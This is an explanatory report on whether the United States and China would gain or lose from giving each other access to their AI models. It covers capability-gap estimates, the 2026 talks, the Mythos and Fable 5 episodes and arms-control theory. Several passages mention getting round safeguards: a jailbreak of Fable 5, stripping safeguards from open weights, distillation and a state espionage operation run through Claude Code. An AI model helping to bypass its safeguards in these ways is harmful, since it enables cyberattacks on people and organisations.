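# Unequal value of mutual model access between a leading and a trailing AI state

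## What the two states would exchange, and how far apart they are

Mutual model access is an arrangement in which two rival states let each other examine their artificial intelligence (AI) models on the same terms. Each government would use it to check what the other's systems can do, roughly as arms inspectors check missile sites. The exchange would usually be unequal because one state, the leader, has more capable models, while the other, the trailing state, is some months behind. Identical terms would therefore give the trailing state access to a stronger model than the leader would see in return. At present the United States leads and China trails. Opinions differ on who would gain or lose from such an exchange, and on whether payments or concessions elsewhere could make up the difference.

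### Depths of access

The models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on large amounts of text and other data. Model access is permission for an outside party, the evaluator, to query, probe or inspect such a model. The depth of access determines what the evaluator receives.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and receive answers. This is enough to test the model, and also to train another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. But the evaluator cannot easily tell whether a poor answer comes from inability or from a safeguard that made the model decline. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran into this problem when they compared Chinese and American models for their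 *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). To measure the most the closed American models could do, they tested them without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get.

With grey-box access, the evaluator may also see token probabilities (how likely each possible next word or word fragment was, according to the model) and reasoning traces (the working text the model writes before it answers). The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning is a good way to find out whether a model can do a task it refuses.

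White-box access is access to a model's weights. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run the model without limit, study its internal computations and remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent Chinese model with public weights at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer could instead let evaluators study the weights on its own premises, without giving them a copy. That would be one form of shielded access, an arrangement that lets an evaluator answer an agreed question about a model while limiting what else the evaluator learns. Even a full set of weights does not include the training data or the record of experiments by which the developer arrived at those weights.

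### Capability, technique and assurance

Capability is what a model can do. It passes to the other side when evaluators use the model's abilities or copy them into a model of their own. Technique is how developers built and trained the model, including which data they chose, which practice tasks they set it, and how they kept the cost down. Assurance is well-founded confidence about what a rival's models can and cannot do. Handing over capability or technique strengthens the rival, but handing over assurance may benefit the state that provides it, for instance if the rival had feared something worse and was preparing for it.

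An agreement is equal in form when both sides get the same rights, such as the same number of queries at the same depth. It is equal in value when both sides gain or lose the same amount by using those rights. The table shows what each state would give the other under an agreement that is equal in form.

| | Leader (United States) | Trailing state (China) |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | How good the rival's best models are; perhaps a few techniques it lacks | How stronger models behave; at greater depth, how American developers build them |
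| What it exposes | Capability and technique that the rival does not yet have | Weak points in its models, and the true size of its lag |
| What assurance it gets | Whether the rival is closer, or its models more dangerous, than public releases suggest | Whether the leader's unreleased models threaten it, and how large the lead is |
| What assurance it gives | What its unreleased models can and cannot do | Whether its published models are the best it has |

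Only the two lower rows are nearly symmetric. The size of the imbalance in the two upper rows depends on how far apart the two states are and how much each can already see of the other.

### The measured gap

Discussions of the gap usually start with an American government estimate. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. It reported on May 1 that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best publicly released American models.

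To get a lag in months, CAISI first had to put all the models on one scale. It borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

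pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance approaches 100 percent as capability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

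CAISI measured the gap in calendar months by finding when American models had reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures imply a much smaller lag. They put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The estimates differ because of the choice of tests. Scores on well-known public exams bunch near the top. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 got 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 97 percent on a mathematics contest, while GPT-5.5 got 96 and 100. The gap was much wider on tests whose tasks are not public. V4 scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, and 46 against 79 on a private part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. A developer can tune a model to a public exam, deliberately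 or not, so the private tests are better evidence, and CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two rivals, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results.

The same bunching probably explains much of the talk of parity. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. A lead of a few percent on a crowded scale can still take months to make up, so neither figure shows how far behind the trailing state is in time.

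The strongest challenge to the eight-month figure came from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported his view under a headline that put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use, and estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

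The official tests of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills, where American models had a wide lead. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. They also gave it 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The highest level of success in that test was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. If the two governments had swapped black-box access that week with safeguards off, American evaluators would have gained the use of a model at Kimi K3's level, and Chinese evaluators would have gained the use of the stronger American models.

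The two institutes did not convert these results into months. UK AISI had earlier estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months for open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights), down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported. In September, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), of Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months before. The House Homeland Security Committee took such findings as proof that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. On a broader cyber index, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where closed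 models had been six to seven months earlier. The committee's complaint that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and strip out its safeguards is better supported.

Averages over longer periods give a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Its list of models runs to December 2025. A shorter figure from the same group is for a different comparison. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Press reports from 2026 give both shorter and longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month estimate from Mozilla, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models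 may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Most of these estimates lie between four and nine months, and about half a year is a fair working figure for late 2026. Mowshowitz remarked that the months are "denser now", because a six-month lag covers more capability when progress is faster. CAISI's lag also compares only released models, so it doesn't measure what developers on either side keep in-house, which an access agreement might open up. And part of China's present position already depends on American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other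 routes. If they are right, the gap depends partly on how much access China gets, and a deal that widened access could shrink the lead that the leader is bargaining with.

### What each side can see without a deal

An agreement is valuable to each state only for what it adds to that state's existing knowledge, which differs greatly between the two.

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open-weight. American officials therefore have white-box access to these models without asking anyone. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers it controlled. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, because Moonshot had promised to release the weights but they were not yet due when the first results came out. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on that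 model, citing the specifics of its hosting. Some Chinese models stay closed, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own servers.

The leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models through their own servers, but not in China. American open-weight models are weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI scored at about 140 on its capability index. GPT-5, released the same week with closed weights, scored 150. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview further, opening it only to trusted cyber defenders. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese developers have obtained outputs from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. But American companies can shut such accounts when they find them, and the accounts only give access to versions with safeguards of models already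 on sale.

If an agreement gave each side black-box access to the other's released models, the United States would gain very little, since it can already download most of what China would offer. China would gain lawful and dependable use of models that it now accesses covertly. Nearly all the new value would therefore go to China, even though the terms would be formally equal. Extending the agreement to unreleased models would let American evaluators examine what Chinese laboratories have trained but not published, which they cannot do today. It would also give China access to the models that the United States has most reason to protect.

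These starting points can change. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China closed those models, the United States would lose access it now has for free and would have more to gain from a deal.

### The diplomatic position

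The two governments began to talk seriously about AI safety in 2026. At the time of President Trump's summit in China in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they would set up some kind of protocol on the subject. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that Bessent also said this was possible only because the United States held the lead. On that view, the lead makes cooperation safe, which suggests that Washington would closely examine any exchange that might reduce it.

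In September Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry described as the countries' first dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. But before the summit with Xi Jinping, Trump posted publicly that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is".

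The summit nevertheless produced two agreements, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced. One established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the other a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference between the two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

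Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November. If it took place, neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. The Russian state outlet Sputnik International, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), carried remarks that Bessent made in November to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that the dialogue had been established and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, both of which the leaders had already agreed to in September.

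None of these announcements includes mutual model access, and the public record of the 2026 talks doesn't show that either government has proposed it, although officials may have raised it in private. An incident channel requires much less of both sides, since each government decides what to report and neither has to give the other access to its models. The closest public proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

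## The case that the leader gives away too much

Some American analysts think the United States should refuse such an exchange. They think it would favour China even if both sides kept to the terms, and they do not expect China to do so.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, states the view most bluntly and opposes all AI arms control agreements. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the Virginia think tank whose journal published the article, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes a milder position. Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead and keep Chinese laboratories away from American models, but it also supports talks on safety. Neither publication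 discusses mutual model access by name, but the reasons in both apply to it directly.

### The argument in steps

Applied to mutual model access, the case rests on six premises. Three are empirical:

1. The leader's models can do things that the trailing state's models cannot, so equal access exposes more of the leader's capability and technique.
2. The leader would learn little from the weaker models.
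3. Evaluators with enough access to judge a model can also use it for other purposes or copy from it.

Two are mainly judgments about intent:

4. The trailing state would exploit its access to catch up.
5. The trailing state would evade its own duties, for example by presenting a weaker model than its best, and the leader could not make it comply.

The last is a judgment about what matters most:

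6. The lead is worth more to the leader's security than any assurance it would gain.

If all six hold, the leader should refuse.

The test results from 2026 support the claim that American models are more capable, especially in cyber attack. The United States would learn little from access to Chinese models with public weights, because American evaluators can already examine their inner workings. It is much less certain that it would learn little from models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

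How much evaluators could copy depends on the depth of their access. With a generous allowance of queries, they could also use the model to speed up their own AI research, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do with American models. Anthropic also expects military uses to follow quickly. It argues that the state controlling a model could field a new skill in finding software vulnerabilities or directing drone swarms within weeks of the model gaining it.

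*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, argues that a few months of lead are worth less than Anthropic supposes, because economies and militaries take time to reorganise around a new technology and the effect on national power may be ten years or more away. The objection is weakest for cyber attack, because a hacking unit can use a better tool for finding vulnerabilities without reorganising much.

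Past conduct gives some support to the expectation that China would exploit its access. Dodge and Hochberg point to an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, which targeted about thirty organizations and broke into roughly four. A White House memorandum of April 2026 also accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An access agreement would have rules and monitoring that covert access lacks. But even evaluators who followed every rule would learn something from their access, so the leader could lose something even if its rival were honest.

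The evidence that China would evade its own duties is thinner. Dodge and Hochberg write that China favours arms control on AI "because Beijing intends to cheat and use the tools to create differentiated advantage". In their account, American law makes the United States obey the treaties it signs, while the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that nobody in China obeys them. Their examples are German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet and Russian violations of later arms treaties, and China's behaviour under trade agreements. Only the last involves China, and it concerns market access, where the temptations to cheat and the means of checking compliance are different.

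A second reason given for China's interest is that a trailing state gains when everyone else slows down. This is a fair objection to limits on AI development, but a weaker one to model access, which need not slow anyone.

The argument depends heavily on a judgment about what matters most. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an AI agreement only if its leaders think it will bring a comparative advantage. They are counting relative gains, which are changes in a state's position against its rival. On that measure, whatever improves China's position worsens America's, so no agreement can leave both states better off. Someone who thinks that both countries could suffer from the same AI accident, and that both would gain by preventing it, will reject this measure.

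### What the holders propose instead

Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny capability to China and its partners as broadly as it can. They propose strict export controls on chips, cloud computing, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people, along with industrial policy coordinated with allies. They cite estimates that the West's hold over the key inputs will last another five to ten years. According to a footnote in their article, a Claude model wrote most of the section containing these proposals, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. They conclude that the United States has to restrict its adversaries' access while it develops AI as fast as possible, and they write, "This will not involve their cooperation."

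The same section compares AI governance with Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison is a useful warning that an agreement can spread the technology it is supposed to control, but it isn't exact, because Atoms for Peace was meant to transfer technology. Under an access agreement, any transfer would be a side effect that the parties could try to limit.

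Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To achieve this, it wants Washington to close the routes by which Chinese laboratories obtain American computing power: smuggled chips, data centres in third countries, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Washington to restrict model access, make distillation by these laboratories clearly illegal, and help American developers share intelligence about it. It warns that the advantage "will be lost if it is given directly to our competitors". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, because they would hold back some of its cheapest competitors.

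Anthropic nevertheless supports safety dialogue with Chinese AI experts where that is possible. It fears that in a close race developers on both sides would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It argues that a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China and more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for governments to verify each other's commitments, which is consistent with securing the lead before negotiating.

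A larger American lead makes an exchange of model access on equal terms more lopsided. The conditions that Anthropic considers best for talking to China are therefore the ones in which the United States would have the most to lose by opening its models, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that such a dialogue would lead to mutual access.

### The request for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to trusted partners. That month, a Chinese participant in an unofficial meeting asked for access to the model, The New York Times reported in May. The participant represented a Chinese think tank and pressed Anthropic officials for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, according to telecomlive's retelling, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Anthropic refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's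 *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue. These are unofficial talks among experts, which often help prepare for talks between governments. The request was therefore unofficial, and the refusal came from a company. But the news alarmed the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the Times they believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the approach.

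Opponents of an exchange see the episode as confirmation that Chinese institutions want what the leader has. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with it, because a government that was afraid of Mythos would also have asked for access, to find out what the model could do to its networks. Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing was privately worried about the model even as it promoted open AI to the world. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while the other had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

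China also had a defensive reason to want access to Mythos Preview. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and Chinese defenders could presumably have used it in the same way. But a model that finds vulnerabilities for a defender also finds them for an attacker, and much of the world runs the same software. Letting the rival use a model like Mythos for a few weeks could therefore harm the leader, even if the rival never copied it.

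### What Washington paid to restrict access

Two months later the US government showed how much it would give up to keep such a model out of foreign hands. On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 12 the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

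According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. The immediate cause was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the findings minor.

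Concern about China may have contributed to the export controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations. Another report, *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, traced the controls to a dispute over access for SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials alleged had ties to China. These accounts differ and rest largely on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how much of the decision was about China.

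On June 26 the government eased the restrictions by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted them on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

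The order cut off customers around the world from a product they were using, and politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American companies. Days later, China's Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and its shares rose by as much as 48 percent. Jake Sotiriadis, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, argued in the Washington Examiner (*America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it*, 2026) that if the United States restricts access to its technology too tightly, it will look like an unreliable supplier and drive partners towards Chinese models.

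Washington accepted this drawback to stop what seems to have been a small leak. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so China already had this capability. Officials may have feared that a worse jailbreak would follow.

Washington lifted the controls on foreign access once the safeguards were tighter and the company had agreed to more government testing, so it evidently did not regard all foreign access as intolerable. China remained excluded throughout because Anthropic does not allow use of its products from there. An access agreement with Beijing would require much more, since evaluators usually need the safeguards off to learn what a model can do. Those safeguards made foreign access acceptable to Washington in June.

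### Kinds of cooperation that expose less

The objection so far treats cooperation as one thing, which the leader can accept or refuse. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, break it into parts. They describe four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on AI safety research. The work could:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones
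- improve the rival's capabilities relative to the state's own
- reveal other secrets, such as weak points in national infrastructure
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

Bucknall and colleagues call the second item differential advancement, and it is the general form of the leader's objection. It is useful to keep it separate because a project that is harmless in every other respect can still help the trailing state more than the leader. They assess four areas of cooperation against these risks and judge two of them less challenging.

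| Area | How it could help a rival catch up | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms: ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | Checks could uncover unknown properties of a model, unless both sides limit them to agreed facts | Less challenging |
| Protocols: shared safety practices and reporting standards | Hardly at all, if they only write down what both sides know | Less challenging |
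| Infrastructure: shared computing or testing software | The rival could use it for its own development, though partners would probably notice | More challenging |
| Evaluations: methods for testing what a model can do | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve the rival's models | More challenging |

The distinction between verification and evaluation matters most for model access. An evaluator who tries to find out what data a developer trained a model on is looking for new information. If the developer names a dataset and the evaluator only confirms or refutes the claim, the evaluator learns one thing that both sides agreed on beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Shielded access to AI models would work on the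 same principle.

Open-ended access to a rival's models should be grouped with evaluations. Joint tests may require privileged access to the models, and the testing methods can also be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A developer trying to produce a dangerous skill can also use a test for that skill to measure progress.

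The study's ratings therefore support the leader's objection to broad inspection, but they don't support a general refusal. The study adds that states need not avoid the more challenging areas. It covers joint research, which is not quite the same as governments inspecting each other's models, and it does not weigh the benefits.

Bucknall and colleagues are less pessimistic about cheating than Dodge and Hochberg. They worry that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and then feign compliance, but they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also note that Chinese organisations have used international technical standards to gain an advantage over foreign companies in China, but describe such misuse as the exception in standard-setting.

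The official talks have begun in the safer areas. In September 2026, the two presidents agreed on an incident channel, which is close to the incident-reporting standards that Bucknall and colleagues list under protocols. Treasury Secretary Bessent has since said the dialogue will also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. This falls under evaluations, where the leader has more to lose, although the two governments could compare testing methods without giving each other access to any models.

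### What the leader cannot see if it refuses

The main reply to the objection is that refusing an agreement also has a drawback, because the United States then cannot examine models that Chinese laboratories have trained but not released. This gap in its knowledge may be growing, since Anthropic itself observes that these laboratories seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves.

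Dodge and Hochberg would answer that an inspection could not fix the problem. They hold that proprietary models make effective verification impossible, and that under past arms treaties the side that complied learned less about the weapons than the side that cheated. They give no example of such a treaty. A simpler and better argument for their position is that a state can hide a strong model but cannot present one it does not have. The United States would therefore learn from an inspection that China's best models were at least as good as the ones shown, but it most wants to know the upper limit on how good they could be.

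Computing power offers another way to estimate that upper limit. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With so few domestic chips, China would struggle to secretly build a model far ahead of the American ones. But the figures leave out smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, which Anthropic says have helped Chinese laboratories stay close. The figures make a hidden Chinese lead unlikely, though they don't rule out a hidden model just behind the frontier with dangerous cyber skills.

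People who hold this view can still answer that the lead itself protects the United States, whatever China has in reserve. American defenders with better models can find and repair weaknesses before a Chinese model can exploit them. This works against deliberate attacks if the defenders act quickly enough. It does little about a Chinese model that escapes its developers' control or that criminals obtain. Anthropic reports that only three of China's 13 top laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year.

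## The case that the trailing state also pays heavily

China might refuse the same exchange because an agreement on equal terms would expose its weaknesses. It has more of them to hide than the United States does, although it has fewer techniques that a rival would want to copy.

American officials can only estimate how far behind the Chinese laboratories are, so they have to allow for a smaller gap than they estimate. This uncertainty helps Beijing in any negotiation. American evaluators who examined China's best unreleased models could measure the gap. If they also learned how developers had trained those models, they could see which chips, data or skills were scarce and how long the laboratories could keep going under American export controls, and Washington could then add pressure where it would do the most damage.

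Governments have refused inspections before to avoid revealing their weaknesses. When the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain opposed them, partly because its own supplies were low. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called it the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman (2019) quote these papers in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* and add that British ministers also worried about what France would see. Britain had guaranteed French security against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and an inspection would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth.

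China, too, has to consider how other countries see its models. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) promoted Chinese models as a way to keep AI out of the sole control of big technology companies. Countries deciding whose models to build on might be less interested in China's if American inspectors reported that its next generation was disappointing.

### Enough to prove compliance, but not too much

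Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, wanted to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their arms, although arms races are expensive for both sides. They think fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because an honest state could let inspectors in, and their theory addresses why such a state often refuses.

In each period of their model, two states divide something they both want. One of them can arm, and the other can monitor it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Without an agreement, the first state will arm, and its rival may respond by arming too or by attacking. Both would do better under a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and receives a larger share in return. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding arming and conflict.

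The deal holds only if cheating does not pay. Suppose that monitoring catches an attempt to arm with probability τ if the attempt has not already succeeded. *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight that both states put on the next period. The condition is then

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, which is the surplus multiplied by the probability of detection. Better monitoring raises the left side, so a deal needs a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min.

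But inspectors who look for banned weapons also see other things, such as the layout of a base or the condition of the troops. The more they see, the better their own state would do in a war or an arms race. Above some level of monitoring, τ_max, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max.

If τ_min is higher than τ_max, any monitoring that would satisfy the inspecting state would endanger the state it inspects. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep its part later. Here the inspecting state cannot make that promise. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

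In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state will keep inspectors out even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of cheating. They also extend the model to two states that inspect each other, and find that there is no deal if the trade-off between openness and security is too severe for either state. American fears about losing technique and Chinese fears about exposing weakness would therefore not cancel out, and either could prevent an agreement.

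The theory concerns agreements to limit arms, while mutual model access need not limit anything. This probably makes the trailing state's position worse. Under an arms agreement, both sides save the cost of weapons they no longer build, which helps offset the risks of inspection. Under an agreement for access alone, any saving would have to come from reassurance, for example if one state learned that a threat did not exist and stopped preparing for it.

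### Inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to check whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had already concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. Only very intrusive inspections could have confirmed that the programmes had stopped.

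The sites that inspectors most needed to see were essential to Saddam's safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both guarding him and concealing the weapons programmes. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the security office or similar sites. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

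Coe and Vaynman rely on Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the usual explanation that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. They go further and conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because it assumes that Washington would have accepted a clean inspection result. There is much better evidence that Iraq feared the inspections as a means of espionage.

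Beijing could have a similar worry even without fearing a coup. The United States openly tries to slow Chinese AI development, and its evaluators' findings would help it do so. The usual remedy is to give the work to a neutral body that reports only whether each side has complied, but American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations.

### What the Soviet Union did not want to show

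In 1951 the CIA assessed which superpower would gain more from inspecting the other. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was poor. The United States would gain more of what the report called collateral information, such as economic conditions or the standard of military training, because Soviet society was so closed. In general, equal inspections favour whichever side knew less beforehand. In AI, neither country is consistently the more open one, since China publishes many of its models but keeps much else secret, while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed.

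For most of the Cold War, the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. An American government paper of 1963 attributed the refusals mainly to a fear that inspectors would help locate targets for an attack. Most of the superpowers' agreements therefore covered weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly over inspections. The SALT I talks succeeded because by then each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite.

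Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned missiles small enough to move at night. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. American engineers found a narrower method for a factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. An X-ray scanner at the exit measured each missile's second stage to tell the two apart without opening the canister.

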